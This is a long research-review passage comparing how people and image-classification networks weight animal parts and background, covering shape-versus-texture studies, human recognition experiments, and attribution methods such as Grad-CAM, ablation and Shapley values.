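Several later studies attribute part of the texture result to the test images. Style transfer paints the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, so the picture contains far more elephant than cat. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the painted background to white. They compared each image with one that shared its shape and one that shared its texture, and recorded which of the two the network represented as more similar. With the background in place, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose shape 2% of the time. On plain white it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and vision transformers chose shape 70–80% of the time. An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape often, which suggests that the test was too easy because the matching silhouettes were in the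 same position. With the shapes in random positions, the models' preferences varied more but still favoured shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by weakening one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the whole animal but leaves fairly large pieces, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller forms such as a muzzle. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

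| | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 3 by 3 | 97 | 83 | 94 | 96 |
| Shuffled, 6 by 6 | 76 | 28 | 62 | 76 |
| Texture smoothed | 98 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| Colour removed | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. The comparison between columns is convincing, but the comparison between rows is less so. They found that the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Some of the damage from shuffling may therefore be due to its removing more information, and the cuts between squares also add false edges.

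Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticised the test images more directly in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in two sets of images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement about the texture was only 0.29 on the older set, compared with 0.80 on their own images. They also object to the shape-bias score, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. Their replacement uses separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, and scores each by how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels. Texture's share for ResNet-50 is 0.49, against 0.77 on the older images. A different choice of classes could raise or lower that figure, since the shapes come from objects such as clocks and the textures from others such as strawberries.

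*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still uses the older test, as one of six comparisons between networks and people. But *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) shows that a higher shape bias need not mean better perception of shape. Its test uses generated sets of 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model passes only if it identifies both animals correctly, and guessing would succeed about once in 81 tries. Two vision transformers with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet passed on 24% and 78% of the pairs. Training on style-transfer images greatly raised a network's shape bias but had little or no effect on this score.

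Many older networks depend on small local forms and make poor use of the overall arrangement, while some newer ones come close to people on both, so the claim that networks rely on texture now looks too simple. In a part list, a local form such as the outline of an ear should count towards the weight of the head, but the overall arrangement belongs to no part. Covering a part doesn't cleanly separate local form from arrangement. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out a torso, its boundary remained visible, and they note that the network could still use it.

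### Background as an extra category

Background can be a category of its own, defined as everything outside the animal's outline. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks classified pictures better than chance after the experimenters removed the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that about 3% of the AlexNet filters they examined responded consistently to background such as grass, road or sky. That is probably an underestimate for whole photographs, because they cropped each picture closely around the object.

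Leaving background off the list of parts can make very different networks look the same. Suppose covering the head, torso and legs lowers one network's score by 3, 2 and 1, and covering the background lowers it by 4. Dividing each drop by the total gives weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40. Without background, the head, torso and legs get 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A second network with the same three drops and no reliance on background would get those same three weights, so the shorter list can't be used to tell which of the two would fail on a cow at the beach.

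Cutting the animal out beforehand, as Ge and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the resulting weights apply only to decisions about cut-out animals. Their 58% for colour in birds doesn't measure the influence of sky or water. "Background" also combines things that researchers may want to separate, such as grass, a rider and a copyright tag, so anything that recurs with one class should have its own entry. People need the same entries on their list, because otherwise there is no human figure to compare with, for example, a background weight of 0.40 for the network.

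## Measuring which parts people rely on

Researchers can estimate how much weight people give each part of an animal by asking them which parts matter, or by testing how well they recognise animals when some parts are missing. Asking takes minutes, but the answers are opinions. Recognition tests come closer to measuring what recognition depends on, but they need many more trials and can mislead in other ways.

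### Asking for a ranking

In the simplest survey, each participant ranks parts such as the head, torso and legs by their importance for recognising a named animal. Wang and Zhu got their human weights from such a ranking. A ranking doesn't show how much more important one part is than another. If one person would divide 100 points among the three parts as 60, 25 and 15, and another as 35, 33 and 32, both would give the same ranking. Asking participants to assign points records this difference, but few people can say confidently whether the torso deserves 25 points or 30.

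The participant also has to imagine a photograph, probably a clear side view, whereas the network's weights come from actual photographs, where the head may be turned away or hidden behind a fence. Showing participants those photographs during the survey removes the mismatch.

### Do people know their own weights?

The best evidence on how accurately people can report their own weights comes from research on choices between options with several attributes, such as flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. The researcher first infers the weights from what a person chooses. A common model gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as

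P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)),

where d₁ is A's advantage over B on the first attribute and w₁ is that attribute's weight. A computer then searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. Someone who keeps taking the larger flat despite the rent will get a high weight for size, whatever that person says about money. Finally, the researcher asks for the person's own estimate of the weights and compares the two sets.

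*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how heavily people said they weighted each attribute with the weights inferred from their choices. It did this in five studies, with choices such as homes to rent and movies to watch. The average correlation between a participant's stated and inferred weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between a third and a half of participants also described their overall method of choosing fully correctly, including any mental shortcuts, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A sample of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

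*Parental rights or parental wrongs* found a weaker match between stated and inferred weights when parents chose between schools. For each of seven attributes, the researchers correlated the weights inferred from choices with parents' ratings of importance. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and averaged 0.39. The researchers also calculated which school each parent would have picked under the stated weights, and the pick changed in 464 of 2,828 choices (16.41%).

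The two sets of correlations may differ less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The first compares attributes within one person, and the second compares people on one attribute. Suppose three people's choices give the head weights of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, but the weights they state are 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50. If each person also ranks the other parts correctly, the match within each person is close, but the correlation for the head across the three people is −1. The within-person correlations, which are the more favourable, matter more for comparing a network with the average person.

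Neither result applies directly to vision. A person choosing a flat has the attributes laid out in words and time to think about them, while recognising a horse takes a fraction of a second and involves no list. People can even recognise things without knowing it. Fabre-Thorpe (2011), in *The characteristics and limits of rapid visual categorization*, describes an experiment in which people looked straight ahead while photographs flashed up far to one side. With pictures centred 70 degrees away, they detected animals with over 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, yet they said they were only guessing. People who don't know they saw an animal can hardly report which part they recognised it by. They may well do better in less extreme cases, such as a horse in plain view, but it still seems safest to treat a ranking as a rough guide to the order of the parts and to get the sizes of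 the weights from behaviour.

### Flashed scenes with parts missing

People recognise an animal in a clear photograph almost every time, so an experimenter has to make the task harder before a missing part can affect their performance. One way is to show each picture very briefly. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (Macé, Joubert and colleagues, 2009), a participant holds a finger on a button and a photograph appears for 26 milliseconds. The participant lets go as fast as possible if it contains an animal and keeps pressing otherwise, which psychologists call a go/no-go task. People usually get about 94% of the pictures right.

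In *Key Visual Features for Rapid Categorization of Animals in Natural Scenes*, Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe (2010) gave 40 people a rapid animal categorization task with 400 natural scenes, and analysed how accuracy and speed varied with what each scene contained. When the eyes, mouth or limbs were missing, accuracy dropped by 3.3–7.5% and the median response came 7–16 milliseconds later. Performance was best when the animal stood in a typical posture and filled about 20–30% of the image. Colour and brightness slightly affected accuracy and had no critical effect on speed.

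The researchers also tracked a measure known as d′ ("d-prime") over the course of the responses. It combines hits, the animal scenes that a person responds to, with false alarms, the other scenes that the person responds to by mistake:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone with 95% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 3.29. Someone who lets go of the button for every picture has 100% hits but also 100% false alarms, and so shows no ability to tell the scenes apart. By plotting d′ against reaction time, Delorme and colleagues could see when a feature began to matter. The eyes, mouth and limbs already made a difference when people had produced only 15–25% of their responses, so these parts influence even fast decisions.

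The effects are real but small. A delay of 16 milliseconds is about 4% of the typical response time in Macé and colleagues' version, which was a little under 400 milliseconds. No single part is necessary for seeing that a scene contains an animal. The results also don't translate neatly into weights for head, torso and legs, because the eyes and mouth both belong to the head and the list of diagnostic parts doesn't include the torso.

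Even if people respond more slowly when a part is missing, its absence may not be the cause. In natural scenes, parts are missing because of the camera angle or because something is in the way. A cow with no visible eyes may be facing away, in an unusual posture, or far off, and any of these could slow people down. Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010), in *Animal detection in natural scenes*, found a similarly misleading correlation with the power spectrum, which describes how much of a picture's variation is coarse and how much is fine. Pictures that were easy to classify tended to have a certain spectrum, but people performed about equally well when the experimenters altered it. The likely explanation is that stock photographers tend to set the animal apart from its background, which changes the spectrum and may also make the animal easier to spot. Macé and colleagues took their pictures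 from Corel, a stock library. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* used both Corel and a second collection, ANID, which is a sensible precaution if the weights are meant to hold outside a single set of photographs.

### Covering parts at random

To separate a missing eye from a distant cow, the experimenter can cover parts of the same photographs. On each trial, a computer tosses a coin for every part and covers it or leaves it visible. Because the coin tosses are independent, the other parts are visible equally often whether or not the head is. The effect of a part is then simply the accuracy with it visible minus the accuracy with it covered. Here is an invented result for one person and 200 trials, with each part visible in 100 of them:

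| | Correct when visible | Correct when covered | Difference | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.68 |
| Torso | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 0.23 |
| Legs | 77% | 73% | 4 points | 0.09 |

The last column gives the human decision weights. The weight for the legs is nearly useless because the standard error of that four-point difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is about six points. Reducing this error to two points would take about 1,900 trials. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, similarly note that reverse correlation, which involves altering a picture in many ways and inferring from people's decisions what they used, typically needs thousands of trials per person. This is true even for faces and artificial shapes, which vary much less than animals do. Measuring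 a few large parts instead of every location, and pooling many people's results, makes the number of trials manageable.

The effect measured by random covering also depends on how well the parts can stand in for each other. Suppose people name a horse correctly 95% of the time if they can see its head or its torso, and 50% of the time if they can see neither. Covering only the head doesn't lower accuracy, because the torso is still visible. Under random covering, the torso is also hidden half the time, so accuracy without the head averages 72.5% and the head's measured effect is 22.5 points. Both figures are correct, so an experimenter who covers one part at a time with people and several at once with the network could find a disagreement that comes entirely from the difference in covering methods.

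### Games in which players reveal the picture

Linsley and colleagues built an online game, Clicktionary, to avoid those thousands of trials by letting people choose what to reveal. Two players form a team. The "teacher" sees a photograph of 300 by 300 pixels, and the "student" sees a blank square and a text box. As the teacher clicks and drags the mouse over the photograph, 18-by-18-pixel patches of it appear on the student's screen. The student types guesses until one is right. The team's score is the number of patches used, with fewer being better, and the players swap roles after each round.

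Several rules limit how the teacher can reveal the picture. Once painting starts, it continues until the student gets the answer or skips the picture. Patches appear at random intervals of 50–300 milliseconds, so every teacher reveals the picture at about the same speed. Each new patch has to touch the area around the last one, so teachers can't scatter dots across the whole animal or draw its outline as a hint. Each photograph's map shows the average number of patches at each pixel across all teacher-student pairs.

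Linsley and colleagues ran the game three times, with 46, 14 and 12 participants. They randomly split the participants into two groups, compared the groups' average maps and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlations were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85, so the maps are quite stable. But pairs that needed few patches produced more concentrated maps than pairs that needed many, which suggests that averaging can obscure differences in strategy.

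Clicktionary needed two players at once, which limited it to a few hundred images. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. A player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints the parts most informative for recognising that category. The network receives only the painted regions, somewhat enlarged, and the round ends when the right label is among its top five predictions or after seven seconds. In about eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. For animals, the maps nearly always centred on the face, even for snakes. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), which used these maps, describes the same preference for the front or face of an object and adds that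 players mostly ignored the surroundings.

Linsley and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that ClickMe players, whose partner was a network, learned to paint whatever helped the network. Players did not know how their painting appeared to the network, and an average player saw only 380 pictures, fewer than the number of categories. The 200 most active players did no better in the second half of their rounds (53.61% successful) than in the first (53.64%). On ten photographs that appeared in both games, the ClickMe maps correlated 0.59 with those from Clicktionary.

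The ClickMe maps are noisier for single photographs, since there are only about 2.4 of them per picture. Two players' maps of the same photograph correlated 0.58 on average, compared with 0.18 for maps of different photographs. If two single maps correlate r, a standard formula predicts how well the average of k maps would correlate with the average of another k:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.58 for single maps, averaging two maps gives a reliability of 0.73, and averaging ten gives 0.93. About ten players per photograph would be a good target for estimating part weights in individual pictures. Averaging may explain much of the gap between ClickMe's 0.58 and Clicktionary's 0.88.

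To turn a map into part weights, the researcher lays the part outlines over it and counts the patches on each part. If 70 of 100 patches fall on the head, 20 on the torso and 10 on the legs, the weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. These weights reflect both the player's opinion and the partner's behaviour. The player already knows the answer and reveals the regions they believe should help the partner recognise the animal, and the partner's success shows that those regions were enough. But the round ends when the partner succeeds, so a player who starts with the face may never reveal the legs, even if the legs alone would have worked just as well.

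Linsley and colleagues tested whether ClickMe regions are enough for people to spot an animal. They showed partly hidden pictures to 120 participants, who had 550 milliseconds to see each one and decide whether it showed an animal. Half saw pictures revealed in the order of the ClickMe maps, and their accuracy peaked when only 6% of the pixels were visible. The other half saw regions that attract attention in free viewing, and their accuracy didn't peak until the whole image was visible. So a small region, usually the face, is enough for spotting an animal. It isn't necessary, though, since Delorme and colleagues found that people lost only a few percent in accuracy when the eyes or mouth were missing.

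### Where people look

An eye tracker is a camera that records where on a screen a person is looking. If someone looks at a horse's head for 1.2 of 2 seconds, the head's share of the looking time is 0.60. That share is only a rough proxy for the head's decision weight, but the recording itself is objective, and the person doesn't have to explain anything.

Where people look is a poor measure of which parts they need to name the animal, however. The eye sees sharply only in a small central area, and people move that area to inspect details, some of which have nothing to do with naming the animal. They also take in a good deal from the rest of the picture, so someone may recognise a horse from its overall build at the edge of vision and then look at its face for two seconds. According to Fabre-Thorpe, people typically move their eyes about three times a second, while the earliest correct responses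 in the go/no-go task come in under 300 milliseconds. The flash is too short for people to look from part to part, and they still reach 94% accuracy.

Much eye-movement data also comes from people looking at pictures without a task. Because eye tracking is slow and expensive, the large SALICON collection uses mouse movements during free viewing as a substitute. Linsley and colleagues compared SALICON maps with Clicktionary maps of the same photographs and found a correlation of only 0.14. The correlation between Clicktionary maps and eye movements predicted by a computer model was 0.03. Gaze recorded while people name animals might match better, so these figures are mainly a reason not to use gaze data from another task.

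### The question decides which parts matter

Telling an animal from a truck is a different task from telling a dog from a cat. Macé and colleagues showed people the same photographs but asked some to respond to any animal and others only to dogs. People took 40–65 milliseconds longer to respond when looking for dogs, and the same was true for birds. Most mistakes were responses to other animals. Fabre-Thorpe reports that people looking for birds often responded to fish, and people looking for dogs mistook mainly wolves, foxes and bears for them.

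In a second experiment, Macé and colleagues kept the question "is it a dog?" but changed the other pictures. When none of them contained an animal, people found dogs as quickly as they found animals in general, presumably because any sign of an animal was now enough. The task therefore depends on the alternatives as well as the wording of the question. Four legs are enough to pick out a dog among birds and fish but are nearly useless among cats, where people have to use the muzzle or the build. Between two breeds of terrier, the decisive part may be the ears or the coat. These experiments timed decisions and did not measure how much people relied on each part, so it is an inference that this reliance changes with the alternatives, but it's hard to see how it could stay the same.

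People's knowledge of animals also matters. Dog and bird experts can name a breed or species as quickly as other people say "dog" or "bird", and Macé and colleagues excluded such experts from their groups. A veterinarian may weight parts quite differently from a student when identifying breeds.

It is easy to mistakenly compare a network with people who were answering a different question. In Clicktionary, the expected answer for a picture of a border collie was "dog", whereas a network trained on ImageNet has to pick the breed from 1,000 labels. For the mammal study, the matching question for people would be "cat, dog, cow, horse or panda?", with no other answers allowed.

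### A workable protocol

For those five mammals, 48 people and 200 photographs (40 of each animal) would be enough to estimate average weights reasonably precisely. The head, torso, legs and background can each be visible or covered, which gives every photograph 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. Each person sees each photograph once, briefly, and presses one of five keys. The computer rotates the versions so that three people see each version of each photograph. The version with everything covered shows whether people favour one key when no region is visible.

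This makes 9,600 trials, and each region is visible in half of them. If all trials were independent, the standard error of a region's effect would be at most about 1 percentage point overall and a little over 2 points for a single animal. But responses by the same person resemble each other, as do responses to the same photograph, so a sound error range requires recalculating the weights many times, each time drawing whole people and whole photographs at random from those in the study. A short pilot should come first, to find a display time at which people make some mistakes but do much better than guessing.

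Repeated trials should use new photographs of the same animal. A person who has already seen the whole horse can remember it when the head is covered, and Fabre-Thorpe reports that training on a set of scenes improved performance on the difficult ones. To check whether people are consistent, the experimenter can show about 20 pictures again in the same versions a week later and exclude these repeats from the weights. The ranking survey should come last, so that thinking about parts doesn't change how people look at the pictures. The experimenter can then compare the stated weights with the measured ones for the same 48 people.

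The results should include the spread between people as well as the mean, although this design measures the spread less well. Each person contributes only about 100 trials with the head visible and 100 with it covered, so the standard error of one person's head effect is up to 7 points. People will therefore appear to differ even if they are all alike. If the individual effects have a standard deviation of 9 points and chance accounts for 7 of that, the true standard deviation between people is √(9² − 7²), or about 5.7 points. To measure how well people agree with each other, the researcher can split the participants in half at random, calculate the weights for each half and repeat this many times, as Linsley and colleagues did with Clicktionary. If the head's weight is often as far apart as 0.50 in one half and 0.38 in the other, a network weight of 0.44 is not evidence that the network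 differs from people.

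## Measuring which parts the network relies on

Measuring a network's reliance on parts needs no volunteers, because researchers can run the network on any number of altered photographs and read every number inside it. But different methods can assign quite different weights to the same parts in the same network. The four main methods are the gradient at a feature, the brightness of a heat map over a part, ablation (covering a part and recording how far the class score falls) and Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of covered parts.

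### The gradient at a feature

The network weights in the mammal study are gradients at the concept features. Wang and Zhu took the idea from Grad-CAM, which works in two steps. It first averages the gradient over each feature map:

α_k = (1/n) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(u,v),

where y is the class score, A_k(u,v) is the value of feature map k at location (u,v), and n is the number of locations. It then multiplies each map by its α, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

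heat map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k).

Wang and Zhu compute their weights from the gradient alone, without the multiplication in the second step. The weights therefore depend on the scale of each feature, which has no effect on the network's decisions.

To see why, multiply the parameters that produce the head feature by 10, so that every number *a* in the feature becomes 10*a*. Then divide the parameters *w* that the next layer applies to this feature by 10. Nothing changes downstream, because

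(w/10) × (10a) = w × a.

The network gives every photograph the same scores as before, but the gradient with respect to the head feature has fallen from *w* to *w*/10. Suppose the head and torso features are single numbers, both equal to 3, and the next layer multiplies each by 2:

| | Head gradient | Torso gradient | Head's share | Head gradient × activation | Torso gradient × activation | Head's share |
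|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.50 |
| After rescaling | 0.2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.50 |

The head's share of the decision, as measured by the gradient, drops from half to a tenth, although the two networks behave identically. The gradient multiplied by the activation (the feature's current value) stays at 6 because the factors of 10 cancel. Rescaling leaves Grad-CAM's final heat map unchanged for the same reason.

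Training doesn't necessarily settle the scale either. In the mammal network, a separate module also turns the head feature into a drawing, but dividing that module's first parameters by 10 would leave the drawings unchanged too. All three losses would then stay the same, so they don't determine the scale. The four features may still have similar scales, but Wang and Zhu don't report them. The weight of 0.33 for shape could therefore mean that the network relies more on shape, or only that the numbers in its shape feature are small.

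Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, reach the same correction by a different argument. If a classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed parameter and adds up the results, its gradient is the list of parameters. That list is the same for a horse, a cow or a blank wall, so it can't show what mattered in a particular picture. They suggest measuring how the output changes as part of the input fades out. If the input is multiplied by a mask that starts at 1 everywhere, the gradient with respect to the mask is the original gradient times the input.

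Gradient times activation still depends on what counts as zero. If we add 5 to the head feature in the example and lower the constant term in the next layer by 10, the scores again stay the same, but the head's contribution rises from 2 × 3 = 6 to 2 × 8 = 16. The method works best where a value of zero means that the network detected no sign of the part. It also extrapolates from a small change, so it can be badly wrong when the score is a nonlinear function of the feature.

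### Heat maps over annotated parts

Researchers can calculate part weights by adding up or averaging the heat map values inside each part, much as they do with a ClickMe map. Adding favours large parts such as the torso, and averaging favours small, bright ones such as the eyes.

Fong and Vedaldi carried out an early comparison of this kind. Their heat map is a mask that specifies how strongly to blur each location. A computer adjusts it over 300 rounds to make

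λ × (amount blurred) + (probability of the class)

as small as possible, where λ sets the price of blurring. The result is a small region whose loss is enough to stop the network from recognising the object. They applied the method to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet.

To test this, they took 3,558 images from 76 animal classes, in which annotators had marked visible eyes and feet with points, and averaged the mask in a 5-by-5 window around each point. In their mask a low value means strong blurring, and so an important location. The eyes had the lower average in all 76 classes. The size of the gap varied a great deal, though. For tigers the value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes, while for bison it was only 1.07 times, which is almost no difference. (These two ratios come from 25 and 22 images.)

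The result is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns one old network. It also can't provide a full set of weights, because a small window around an eye doesn't measure the whole head, and the torso isn't included. Still, the result has a consistent direction across 76 classes, which most studies of animal parts don't show.

Heat maps made by different methods often disagree, and sometimes a simple test shows which to believe. When a method other than their own highlighted the back bumper in a photograph of a truck, Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, and the probability of the correct label rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

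With vision transformers, the name of the method doesn't fully specify how a map was made. A transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then mix information between tokens through a process called attention. There is no obvious equivalent of the feature maps that Grad-CAM was designed for, so users have to choose a layer, a quantity within that layer and a way of averaging the gradients. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible combinations for a single standard model. They tried many of them on one photograph of a terrier. Some maps were bright over the dog, some over its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Certain maps from the last layer were nearly blank, because the classifier uses only one special summary token at that point.

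Wall and colleagues also audited 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to such models. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 (15%) justified their version or cited earlier work that had adapted the method to transformers. The audit covers a limited set of venues, but it suggests many published maps can't be reproduced from their descriptions. This is a serious problem for part weights, because a researcher with 100 maps to choose from could probably find one that puts most of the weight on the head and another that puts it on the torso.

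The usual check on a heat map is the deletion test. It covers the brightest pixels first, then the next brightest, and so on, and averages the probability of the class along the way:

deletion score = (1/N) Σ f(image with the k brightest pixels covered),

where k runs from 1 to N, the number of pixels. A low score means that the probability fell quickly, as it should if the bright pixels matter. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, go further and train a second network to produce maps that do well on this test and on its reverse, in which the pixels are added to a blank image. But if covering pixels is the standard that a heat map has to meet, it may be simpler to cover the parts themselves.

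### Covering one part at a time

Ablation takes one sentence to describe. Run the network on the photograph, cover the part, run it again, and calculate

drop = 100% × (f(original) − f(part covered)) / f(original).

In *HOLMES*, Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024) measured how much VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, relies on each part, without needing outlines of the parts in each photograph. They trained a small classifier on VGG16's own features to tell parts apart, such as a horse's head from its legs. Then they used Grad-CAM on that classifier to locate each part in a photograph of the whole horse, painted the located region grey and recorded how far VGG16's confidence in the original class fell. The first test used 13 classes from PASCAL-Part. For birds, cats, dogs and horses, the parts were head, torso, leg and tail, which is close to the mammal study's list. The second test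 used 81 ImageNet classes, with pictures of the parts from web searches.

| | PASCAL-Part | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop from covering one part | 49% | 42% |
| Average drop from covering the most important part | 82% | 73% |

The second row averages the largest drop in each photograph, which may come from the head in one and the legs in the next, so it must be at least as high as the average for any single part.

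On ImageNet, the average largest drop varied widely by class, from 23% for zebras to 95% for Persian cats. The zebra's figure is probably low because stripes remain visible on the rest of the animal whichever part is covered. A Persian cat with its face covered shows little but fur, and could be one of several other kinds of cat on ImageNet's list.

Confidence percentages can exaggerate or hide differences in how much the network relies on each part. Suppose a network has only two classes, and covering a part lowers the correct class's lead in score, measured before the softmax, by 2 points. If the lead was 5 points, the probability of the correct class falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, a drop of 4 percentage points. If the lead was 3 points, the probability falls from 95.3% to 73.1%, a drop of 22 percentage points. It is therefore better to calculate part weights from the class score before the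 softmax, or at least to report both measures.

The regions were also approximate. Dibitonto and colleagues kept about the brightest 17% of each part's heat map, so the patch removed for a tail was about as large as the one for a torso. This takes away the advantage that large parts usually have, but the patch for a thin tail must then cover much besides the tail. They acknowledge that patches for neighbouring parts, such as a horse's legs and hooves, could be almost the same, and that a patch over the legs might include some grass. The 49% is good evidence that VGG16 is easily disturbed by losing a sixth of the picture around a part, but weaker evidence about the part itself.

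### What the grey patch does

When a grey rectangle covers a horse's head, a person understands that something is in the way, but a convolutional network cannot treat part of its input as missing, so it processes the rectangle like the rest of the image. The network was trained on photographs without such rectangles, so its score may fall because the patch is unfamiliar rather than because the head is hidden.

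In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much blacking out small squares of ImageNet photographs distorts the predictions of a ResNet-50. As more squares went black, the network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

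They then examined LIME, a method that covers regions of a picture in many combinations and scores each region by its effect on the network's answer. When they ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than random choices would. In a deletion test on the same network, covering randomly chosen regions changed its answers about as quickly as covering the ones LIME had picked, so a researcher could not have used that test to tell a good explanation from a meaningless one.

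A single head-shaped patch probably disrupts the network less than dozens of scattered black squares, which can resemble a crossword. Grey may also be less disruptive than black. But Dibitonto and colleagues themselves observed that patches of constant colour add new shapes to the picture and push the network somewhat towards objects with similar shapes. Fong and Vedaldi found blurring less prone to such effects because it doesn't create sharp edges. A blurred torso keeps its colour and rough outline, though, so blurring may remove too little.

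There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- Cover an area of the same size and shape somewhere else, such as on the grass. If a patch on the head lowers the score by 6 and the same patch on the grass lowers it by 5, the head's own effect may be close to 1.
- Repeat the measurement with grey, blur and another fill, and trust only the differences between parts that appear with all of them.
- In a vision transformer, leave out the tokens for the covered patches altogether. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one.
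- Train the network on pictures with pieces missing. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet with half of the squares removed at random, and its answers became much more stable. This produces a different network, however, and its part weights may not be those of the original.

### Birds with removable parts

The cleanest solution is to use pictures in which a part can really be absent. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove the beak, they rendered the same scene again without it instead of covering it with a patch. They also removed parts at random from half of the training pictures, so birds with missing parts were not unusual inputs for these networks. When the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted each of those species as a correct answer.

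This gave them a fair estimate of how much each part mattered, which they used to mark other methods. For each picture they ranked the five parts by the fall in the class score and again by a heat map, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Their published score places this correlation on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted back, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the averages are:

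| | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

All three networks classified at least 98% of the test birds correctly, so the low figures aren't due to poor networks. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods find important areas fairly well but don't reliably show which areas matter more, which is what part weights are meant to show.

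The row for gradient times input may not count against the correction recommended above, because it applies to single pixels, where gradients are very noisy, and not to whole concept features. The standard of comparison is also imperfect. With only 50 species, a few parts are often enough to identify a bird, so removing any one of them may hardly change the score, and ranking five tiny changes is partly a matter of chance. Even so, the order of parts in a heat map isn't reliable enough to use without checking it by ablation.

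### Shapley values

Covering one part at a time misleads with networks, as it does with people, when parts can stand in for each other. Suppose the network recognises a horse from the head alone or from the torso alone, and give it a score of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails:

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Head only | 1 |
| Torso only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The score stays at 1 when either the head or the torso is covered, but the network fails when both are covered. Single ablation therefore gives a drop of 0 for each part and wrongly implies that the network relies on neither.

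The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, was designed to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are parts and the payoff is the class score. One starts with every part covered, uncovers them one by one, and credits each with the rise it causes. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For example, if the head or the torso alone raises the score by 1 and adding the other has no further effect, whichever is uncovered first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half.

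For n parts, the formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't include part i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those parts are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

Shapley values have four properties that make them attractive as weights. A part that never changes the score gets a value of zero. Two parts with the same effects get the same value. If two scores are added, each part's values for those scores add as well. The values of all parts sum to how much the score rises when all the parts go from covered to visible. That sum isn't quite the full score, because a network still gives some score for "horse" when every part of the horse is grey.

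The averaging in Shapley values loses information. If the network instead fails when either the head or the torso is missing, single ablation gives 1 and 1, but the Shapley values are again one half each. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish two interchangeable parts from two indispensable ones. Single ablation can, since it gives 0 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. Both measures are worth reporting, especially as the runs needed for Shapley values already include every single ablation.

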